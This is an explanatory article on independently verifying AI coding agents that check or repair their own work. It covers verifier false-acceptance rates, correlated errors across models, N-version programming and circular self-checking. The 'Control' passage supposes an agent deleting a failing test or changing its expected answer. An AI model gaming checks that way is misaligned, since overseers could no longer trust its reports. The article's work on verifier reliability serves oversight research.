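# Independent verification of AI systems that check or repair their own work

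## What makes a check independent?

Independent verification means that someone other than the maker of a product checks it. In software, the practice dates to the early 1970s, when the US Army sponsored a large verification programme for an anti-ballistic missile system. For decades, a second team of engineers did the checking. AI agents (language models that can edit files and run programs on their own) now write, test, grade and repair software, often with the same model in every role. In such a set-up, whether a passed check is good evidence that the work is right depends on what the check is separate from.

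Suppose an online shop asks an agent to write code that grants a refund to any customer who requests one "within 30 days of delivery". The agent takes delivery to mean dispatch, the day the parcel leaves the warehouse, and writes both the code and its tests on that reading. In one test, an order is dispatched on 1 March, the customer requests a refund on 5 April, and the expected result is a refusal. The tests pass, and the agent reports the job as done. But if the parcel arrived on 8 March, the customer made the request 28 days after delivery and is owed a refund. The test misses this error because it counts from the same wrong date as the code.

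The agent here is the *producer*, the model or agent whose output needs checking. The *verifier* is whatever judges that output, which could be another model, a person or a program. Here it is a test suite. The sentence about 30 days is the *specification*, the statement of what the output should do. The *oracle* is the part of a test that supplies the right answer, here "refund" for 30 March and "no refund" for 5 April. The 5 April test could have exposed the mistake if its oracle had been correct, but the 30 March test could not, because it gives the same result on either reading.

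*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a producer that forms its own reading Ŝ of the specification S, then derives both the program P and the tests T from Ŝ. Running T therefore compares P with Ŝ, so P can pass every test and still violate S where Ŝ and S differ.

### Verification, validation and the oracle problem

IEEE (2025), the engineering association that publishes IEEE 1012, a long-standing standard on the subject, distinguishes two aims of checking. Verification determines whether a product conforms to its requirements, while validation determines whether it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

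The refund code fails verification, at least if "delivery" has its everyday sense, because the code and the sentence disagree. It would fail validation if the agent implemented the sentence perfectly but the shop's owner had also wanted people to be able to return Christmas presents in January, and nobody had written that down. In practice, the two failures are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because some traders use "delivery" for the handover to the carrier, and only the shop can settle which it meant. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) describes business requirements in ordinary language as prone to ambiguity, gaps and inconsistency, and the refund rule is at least ambiguous and incomplete.

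Sion and April write the whole chain as two conditions, P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R. The program P must satisfy the specification S, and S, together with a set of assumptions W about the world, must guarantee what the stakeholders require, R. For the shop, W includes the assumption that couriers record arrival dates correctly. If drivers mark parcels as delivered a day early, a program that follows the rule exactly will still turn away some customers who asked in time. Testing P against S cannot reveal this problem or the missing rule about presents. Sion and April leave both gaps to human approval of the requirements and to evidence from live use.

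Some of this work has already moved to human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and asked some of them how AI-assisted coding had changed their reviewing. Of the 322 who answered those questions, 56% agreed and 15% disagreed that they now spend more effort checking that a proposed change addresses the right problem, which is validation.

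Running a program on an input is easy, but knowing what it should return often takes expert knowledge and a lot of labour. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Ma and Eisty note that in complicated cases the correct answer may be unclear or out of reach. The refund rule needs only one fact, the day from which the shop counts, but only the people who run the shop know it, and the agent guessed. When a producer guesses wrong and writes its own tests, the error also makes the result look better. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and adds to its coverage.

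Ma and Eisty tested on a small scale whether a model could write the oracle from the requirement alone. They took ten real bugs from a Java library, turned each fix into a plain-language business requirement, and wrote a reference oracle by hand. Five language models then wrote oracles from the requirements, without access to the source code or example answers. Averaged over the bugs, the best model agreed with the reference oracle on about 89% of test cases and the worst on about 66%. All five failed on one bug, which depended on counting decimal digits. These percentages are of limited use, because the models are well behind those of late 2026 and ten bugs from one library make this a pilot. The more important result is that four of the five models matched the requirement-based oracle better than they matched the actual program's behaviour, which suggests that a verifier working from the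 requirement at least checks for the intended behaviour, even if it makes mistakes.

An independent check still needs the right requirement to check against. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns that people easily mistake a passing test suite for proof that code is correct, and adds that writing a correct specification still takes a human. Ghanem (2026) argues more generally in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that every oracle, whether a model, an analysis tool or a mathematical proof, checks an artefact against a stated property but cannot establish whether that property is the one people wanted.

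### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

Engineers had a working definition of independence long before language models. An annex to the 2004 edition of the standard describes three kinds of independence under the heading of independent verification and validation (IV&V) (IEEE, 2005).

*Technical independence* requires that the checking be done by people who took no part in the development. They should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, and they should use their own test and analysis tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, they first test it, in case an error in it hides errors in the software.

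*Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation does the checking and chooses what to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. The organisation reports its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first.

*Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the verifiers' budget. Otherwise the money can run out before the analysis is complete. A National Academies Press report on Space Shuttle software observed that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent verification when they should expand it.

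These three kinds of independence come in degrees. What IEEE calls classical IV&V has all three, and regulations generally require it for software whose failure could cost lives or a mission. In the weaker "internal" form, colleagues of the developers check the work and may miss an error because they share the "same assumptions" that hid it. The refund tests fit this description. The weakest form is "embedded" verification, where staff from the developer's own organisation join the same reviews as the developers and mainly check that everyone follows procedure. A reviewing agent that the coding agent launches, on the same model and the same budget, belongs near this end of the scale.

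Experience is part of the case for making checks independent. NASA reports that problems on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, even with the agency's best engineers involved, and that new tools and perspectives reveal issues with potentially severe consequences.

Ghanem argues that technical, managerial and financial independence no longer suffice. Two companies can have all three and still license the same language model, or two models trained on much the same public code. They then satisfy the standard but share the models' blind spots. The argument is logically sound, but Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured how large these shared blind spots are across building, defending and testing together.

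### Five ways for a check to be separate

Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. In their version, technical independence depends on context and model, managerial independence on who runs the check, and financial independence on what the verifier gains. Technical independence is worth dividing further because a fresh conversation, a different model and a different method guard against different mistakes.

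| Separate in | Meaning | Nearest kind in IEEE 1012 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The verifier has not seen the producer's conversation, reasoning or draft | Technical (own understanding) |
| Model | The verifier is a different model, from the same family or another developer | Technical, as Sion and April extend it |
| Method | The check rests on something other than a language model's judgement, such as execution, measurement or proof | Technical (own tools) |
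| Control | The producer cannot start, stop, configure or alter the check | Managerial |
| Incentives | The verifier gains nothing when the producer passes | Financial |

**Context.** If a second copy of the same model gets the refund sentence in a new conversation and writes tests before it sees any code, whether it catches the error depends on where the error came from. The first agent may have used the dispatch date because the shop's database had no column for the arrival date. The second copy has not seen the database, so it will probably count from arrival. But if the model generally treats dispatch and arrival as the same, the second copy may well repeat the mistake. Sion and April point out that a verifier that reads the producer's code or notes can inherit the misreading, so the separation is easily lost.

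Sion and April's own experiment gives some support for using a fresh context. An agent wrote three small services from detailed specifications, along with its own tests. Sion and April then planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services to see which ones the tests would catch. The agent's tests caught 85% on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh context, working first from the specification alone and then with the code, caught 95%. The gain came from interactions that the agent had implemented correctly but had not tested. The agent never misread a specification, so the study can't show how often a fresh context would catch a misreading of a word like "delivery".

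Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. A same-model verifier that saw only the specification asked about one of them, how to treat upper and lower case outside the basic English alphabet, in four of five runs. The producer never raised it in its own testing. For the shop, the useful outcome would be a similar question about whether the clock starts at the warehouse or at the customer's door.

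**Model.** A model from another developer catches the refund error if only the first model is prone to the misreading. It misses the error if both models learned the same loose usage from similar text, and it is unlikely to catch it if it is only given the finished code and asked to review it. In the same experiment, a verifier from another developer caught 85% of the planted faults, no better than the producer's own tests, and raised none of the open points about the specification. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the second may just have been the weaker tester, but using another developer's model does not guarantee a better check.

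**Method.** The value of a separate method is easy to overrate. The refund tests already had one of a kind, because a computer executed them and no language model judged the result. Running them reliably showed that the code did what the oracle expected, but the oracle was wrong. A mathematical proof would also have missed the error if the agent had written "dispatch" into the formal statement. Ghanem notes that automatic analysis tools, which are good at finding memory errors and similar bugs, have no basis for detecting mistakes in business rules, since these are mistakes only relative to what somebody intended. Measurement could have caught the error, because the right answers would have come from outside the agent. If the shop had run the new code on last year's requests and compared its decisions with those of its own staff, it would have found a cluster of disagreements over customers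 with slow parcels.

**Control.** Moving the two tests to a server that the agent cannot access would not change the result, because the code passes them there too. Control of the tests matters once one of them can catch the error. If the shop had kept its own test using the 5 April request, the code would have failed it. An agent that controlled the testing could then have deleted that test, changed the expected answer or left the test out of the run. If the agent had not controlled the testing, the shop would have learned of the failure.

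**Incentives.** A verifier with nothing to gain from a pass could still read "delivery" as dispatch. But when everyone wants the job closed, a reviewer may have doubts about the word and let it go, while a verifier that loses nothing by asking is more likely to ask. Sion and April also forbid the verifier to repair what it finds, because a verifier that fixes the code becomes a second producer with the producer's incentives. For outside evaluators of AI systems, the same concern applies to who pays them and who grants them access.

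A fresh context would probably have caught the refund error, and a different model might have, but execution, control or incentives alone would have missed it. The surest remedy is to ask the shop. Sion and April propose doing this through a Verification Contract, a document that lists in plain terms what the software must demonstrate and any open questions. A person approves it before the producer writes any code. An entry for the shop might read, "A customer who asks 28 days after the parcel arrives gets a refund, however long the parcel was in transit." A manager who cannot read code can judge that entry in a few seconds.

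### How common self-checking is

Many organisations already let AI agents check their own work. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents…*. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in showing that code review is inadequate.

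In the same survey, however, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the product. That review may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Reviewers in the last group would have approved the refund code. By contrast, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of open repositories in which many agent-written changes received no human review.

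Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents, which forbid human code review, while the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require a human reviewer for every change. The 47% figure falls somewhere between these policies. It doesn't show whether the reviewing agent starts from the specification in a fresh context or continues the conversation in which it wrote the code, a difference that matters a good deal.

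## How much does a passed check prove?

Suppose the shop's refund code has passed its review. The probability that the code is correct depends on how often the producer's outputs are correct, what share of correct outputs the verifier accepts, and what share of incorrect outputs it accepts. This last share is the verifier's *false-acceptance rate*. If it is high, a pass is only weak evidence that the code is correct, even if the verifier almost never rejects correct outputs.

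### Bayes' rule for a single check

Suppose a producer writes 1,000 pieces of code and gets 800 of them right. The verifier accepts 95% of the right pieces, or 760, and 20% of the 200 wrong pieces, or 40. Of the 800 pieces it accepts, 760 are right, so a pass raises the chance that a piece is right from 80% to 95%.

Now suppose the verifier accepts 95% of the wrong pieces as well. It passes 760 right pieces and 190 wrong ones, so 80% of the passed pieces are right. The owner already knew that 80% of all the pieces were right, so a pass proves nothing about a piece. The verifier did reject 50 pieces, but 40 of them were right.

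| False-acceptance rate | Wrong pieces accepted, of 200 | Accuracy of accepted pieces | Verifier gain | Share of all verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 95% | 15 points | 92% |
| 70% | 140 | 84.4% | 4.4 points | 82% |
| 95% | 190 | 80% | 0 points | 77% |

*Verifier gain* is the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the producer's accuracy without the verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* for a producer that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an output. They ran that procedure on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains correlated with the actual ones, more closely at ten attempts than at three. They prefer gain to the verifier's own accuracy, which can be high even when the verifier is worthless. In the last column of the table, the worthless verifier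 gives the correct verdict 77% of the time, but accepting everything would score 80%.

In general, if the producer is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right outputs at rate β and wrong ones at rate α, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted output is right as pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α). The rule is simpler in odds. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by β/α. A producer that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. A verifier that accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 4.75, giving 19 to 1, or 95%. A pass leaves the odds unchanged if β equals α, and is evidence against the output if β is lower than α.

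The gain from verification depends on the producer as well as the verifier. The same verifier adds about 33 points to a producer that is right half the time, but less than one point to a producer that is right 99% of the time. The ratio β/α also depends on both, because it changes with the kind of error the producer makes. Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the false-acceptance rate has to be measured on the producer's own errors, since a verifier can be excellent at catching random mistakes and poor at catching the ones its producer tends to make. The refund tests, for example, might catch most arithmetic slips, but they always accept code that counts from dispatch.

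### What real verifiers score

Some real verifiers are close to the bottom row of the table. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a small model that accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers on a verification benchmark and rejected about 12% of the right ones. If it checked the 80% producer's answers, about 82% of those it accepted would be correct. Taking the majority verdict over many tries would make things worse, because a verifier that accepts most wrong answers on each try will accept nearly all of them by majority.

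*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, finds that language models acting as judges generally lean towards accepting. In one result it cites, a model judging answers to competition mathematics problems had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If those are shares of the wrong and the right answers respectively, a pass would raise the chance that an answer from the 80% producer is right to about 91%.

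A strict verifier has the opposite problem. The same review describes a mathematics scoring model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If it checked the 80% producer, about 99% of the answers it accepted would be right. But it would reject about half of all answers, and roughly 60% of those would be right, so a failed check would be much weaker evidence than a passed one. The 2% rate may also be too low for real use, because the test used artificially corrupted answers instead of a producer's natural mistakes.

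Programs that models write to check an agent's work tend to be strict too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such programs from 19 models and found that they rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempts to cheat them but only 23% of the valid solutions, so a team that looked only at the first number would think they were excellent.

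### Passing the same check again

Aksu proves that the odds can be multiplied again for a second pass when the verifiers' errors are independent, both among correct outputs and among incorrect ones. If each pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, a second would then raise them from 19 to 1 to about 90 to 1. Repeated runs of one model rarely meet that condition, because the model is more likely than average to miss an error it has already missed.

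Han calculates how reliable repeated checks are when some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass. In one example, the producer is right half the time, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of answers that passed five of them would be right. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 95.3%, so the error rate is about 20 times what independence predicts. After ten checks, the figures are 99.9994% and 98.2%. Han chose the inputs for illustration, and the supporting experiments use simulated data, but the effect is hard to avoid because each check removes the errors that are easy to detect and leaves the harder ones for the next check.

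Errors that the verifier never catches limit how reliable the accepted code can be, no matter how many checks it passes. Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong pieces of code rest on a misreading that the verifier shares. Even if the verifier accepts all 800 correct pieces and eventually catches every other error, it will also accept those 20, so at most 97.6% of the accepted pieces (800 of 820) will be correct.

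Extra checks can even lower accuracy, because real verifiers also reject good work. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But right answers that nearly always pass are rarer in this example than wrong answers that nearly always pass. With more checks, the verifier eventually eliminates right answers faster than wrong ones, so the accuracy of the answers that pass every check rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Han recommends putting the effort into a different model family, kind of evidence or tool instead.

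### Two checkers and the errors they share

With two different checkers, the danger is *false agreement*, in which both accept the same wrong output. Write p₁ and p₂ for their false-acceptance rates and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement as

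FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the two errors, or how much more often they coincide than expected by chance. FA cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), because the checkers cannot share more errors than the better one makes. It also cannot fall below p₁ + p₂ − 1, so if two lax checkers accept 70% and 60% of wrong outputs, at least 30% of those outputs must get past both.

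For checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives an FA of 0.5% when the errors are independent. At ρ = 0.3, the square root is about 0.065, so FA rises to 0.5% + 2.0%, or about 2.5%. FA reaches its maximum of 5% at a correlation of about 0.69. The weaker checker therefore catches 90% of the better checker's errors when the errors are independent, about half at ρ = 0.3, and none at the maximum. The two error rates alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

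By the same formula, a more accurate checker can be more useful than a more independent one. Suppose a team already has the 10% checker and can add either a model that passes 5% of wrong outputs and has a correlation of 0.3 with the first, or a model that passes 30% but makes fully independent errors. Both checkers would pass about 2.5% of wrong outputs in the first pair and 3% in the second. The independent model is the better addition only if its own rate is below about 25%, so it can be almost five times as error-prone as the correlated model and still break even. However, full independence is a generous assumption, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them with one of their methods.

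Gorbett and colleagues also have direct evidence that greater accuracy can reduce shared errors. They compared the yes-or-no answers of 15 models with the readings of probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal activity. Two models both called 13.3% of false claims true, compared with 9.1% for two probes, after an adjustment so that models and probes called claims true equally often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the formula's first term, which depends on accuracy and fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term barely changed. The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. The models also judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output.

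### What agreement reveals without the right answers

All of these calculations need a set of outputs whose correctness is already known. In ordinary use the shop has only the checkers' verdicts, but contradictory statements can still reveal some errors. In one example, Gorbett and colleagues pair the statement that 61 is smaller than 72 with the statement that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a checker that accepts both has made a mistake, and we can tell this without working out which statement is true. If two checkers both accept both statements, they share an error.

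The *consistency floor* is the rate at which both checkers accept both the true and the false statement in a pair, and it sets a minimum for false agreement. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one checker accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. When both checkers flip, their verdicts look the same as two correct answers.

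The refund error would be a shared flip. Two checkers that both count from dispatch will be consistent and unanimous in accepting the false statement "the customer who asked on 5 April was too late" and rejecting the true one, "the customer who asked on 5 April was in time". Gorbett and colleagues prove that the frequency of shared flips cannot be determined from unlabelled verdicts, because swapping which statement is true would leave every verdict unchanged. The only guaranteed upper limit on the rate of false agreement is the rate at which the checkers agree on a statement.

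After a correction for the models' habit of answering yes, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in their answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A checker trained to give consistent answers rarely contradicts itself, so its floor will be close to zero even if it shares many errors. The guarantee also holds only if exactly one statement in each pair is true.

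Statistical methods can go further only by adding an assumption. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates error rates from agreement alone by assuming that the checkers err independently. On film reviews, its estimate of false agreement was below the measured rate for most pairs of models, because it counted shared errors as correct answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* allows repeated verdicts to be correlated, but its method must still assume that the model accepts correct items more often than incorrect ones. That assumption is modest, but it concerns the verifier's reliability, and the verdicts alone can't establish it.

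### Can a source vouch for itself?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a source of information can establish its own reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared the attempt to asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would give the same answer, so the answer can't show which he is.

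The modern debate centers on an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works, though it does. She looks at it, sees "full", and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that on this occasion the gauge matched the tank. After many such readings she has a perfect record of matches, and infers that the gauge is reliable without ever having looked in the tank. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because the gauge is reliable, reliabilism implies that each of her steps is justified. The *bootstrapping problem* is that it apparently also implies that her absurd conclusion is justified.

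Stewart Cohen argues that the bootstrapping problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory that allows "basic justification", in which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* (Van Cleve 2015) explains why rejecting basic justification also causes serious difficulty. If we need grounds for trusting perception before we may use it, and can get those grounds only by perceiving things, we can never start. Cohen answers that careful reasoning can give us some initial grounds for trusting perception before we perceive anything. Van Cleve replies that merely supposing that a card looks red gives nobody a reason to think it is red.

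Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, proposes an explanation of what goes wrong with Roxanne's method. It creates a *no-lose investigation*, which meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not give her justification for believing the claim false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

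Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell true tales of his conquests, or convincing invented ones if he has none. The tales the king hears that evening happen to be true, but they don't help him learn whether the jester is a ladies' man, because he would have heard tales of conquest either way. The jester is certain to pass whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. Roxanne's gauge is just as certain to match her belief about the tank, because she took that belief from the gauge.

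Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know they are conscious could never produce a "no" either, yet it seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that this case fails the first condition, because nobody can begin that investigation without already having justification for the conclusion.

Some philosophers accept some circular support. William Alston argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without using them somewhere in the argument. In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, Steup (2013) makes the same point about memory and concludes that if all circular support were bad, no argument could show anything to be reliable, not even one's car. He distinguishes cases by how people use the source. He considers it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to trust a witness only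 because he calls himself reliable. But when a witness gives long and detailed testimony, a critical listener can use it to judge how reliable he is.

This reply is partly persuasive, because a detailed report gives the reader more chances to find a mistake than a bare assurance does. The shop's owner has nothing to examine if the coding agent reports only that all tests passed, but can see the mistake if it reports that it refused the 5 April request because 35 days had passed since dispatch. A consistency check can likewise expose a model's errors by comparing its own verdicts with each other. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because many errors are consistent.

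Circularity is also easiest to justify for memory and perception, which have no substitute. A verifier is more like the fuel gauge, which somebody can check with a dipstick. The shop could check its verifier by having people establish the right answers for a sample of the producer's real outputs and seeing which errors the verifier accepts. The sample needs many errors to give a precise estimate. If the verifier accepts 10 out of 50 known errors, the best estimate of its false-acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. For the producer that is right 80% of the time, the probability that a passed output is correct could then be anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

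## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A software team that doesn't want its coding agent to check its own work can use a model from another company instead. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Engineers asked a similar question about human programmers long before language models existed.

### N-version programming

In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

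Engineers used pairs of separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates also thought testers could get round the oracle problem by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever they agreed. A team that accepts one AI model's output because another model agrees with it relies on the same idea.

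*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, from which an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

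Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One California program failed on all 323 of the inputs that one Virginia program got wrong. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so the expected overlap by chance was less than one input.

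About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students did this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions.

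Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow very different designs. Their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, had turned up only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail on the same inputs. In their own data, programs had sometimes failed together because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. They added that the UCLA group had not tested for independence, and that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which limited how different the designs could be. Their best answer was a replication by a NASA-led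 group that included one of the critics. That group had tested 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected independence.

Critics objected that Knight and Leveson counted any joint failure, even though a voting system gives a wrong output only if most versions fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, but the objection matters more when someone compares two programs to check their answers, because two different wrong answers still reveal a problem.

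Voting also helped, even though the failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced a rate of about 1 per million for groups of three. Voting therefore removed about 94% of failures, compared with 99.8% under independence.

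They concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming the versions fail independently, not that the technique was useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. The argument continued for years, and in 2005 Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

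### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment from the original specification, with AI agents in place of students. It used 23 models in five agent systems to write 69 programs, split equally among three programming languages. Of these programs, 21 failed the acceptance test, and the agents got no chance to fix them. Shape of Code compares the joint failures with those in the 1986 experiment.

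| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students' programs. But in Pascal and Rust, the agents' programs failed together about 70 times as often as expected by chance, compared with about 10 times for the students' programs. The totals for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that mostly the same few hundred inputs caused several programs to fail in each language. Ron and colleagues found that, as in 1986, combining versions still made the result more reliable than a single program on average.

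Two programs can look quite different and still fail on the same inputs, so reading the code is a poor way to predict whether their failures will overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes measuring three things separately: how differently the programs are written, whether they fail on the same inputs, and how much reliability improves when they are combined.

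### When two models are both wrong

The largest comparisons of language models use multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard from Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

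Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who both got a question wrong would often pick the same one too. The 60% agreement rate also applies only to questions that both models got wrong. If both are wrong on 10% of questions, they share a wrong answer on 6% of all questions.

Kim and colleagues found that, on Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised two models' rate of agreement by about 7 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added 5 or 6. In both datasets, accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Models with different brand names can also make almost the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer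 on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link with accuracy more closely. Raw agreement would make good models look alike automatically, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity removes this effect:

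κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models score 0 for similarity if they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and different wrong answers count as disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it. When the official answer is wrong, two excellent models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one, and such questions make up a larger share of errors as accuracy rises.

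Fewer errors can go undetected even when checkers' errors become more similar. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of wrong outputs, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. By the formula for false agreement, 7.2% of wrong outputs get past both. If better models halve the error rate to 10% but double the correlation to 0.4, 4.6% get past both. However, the second checker then catches only 54% of the errors that the first one misses, down from 64%, at a time when people may be most inclined to rely on it.

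The figure for forecasts is higher but calls for more caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

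These correlations partly reflect how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who know nothing and say 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be off by the same amount in the same direction each time, even though they share no particular misconception. The figures are therefore not comparable with correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared bias.

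### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

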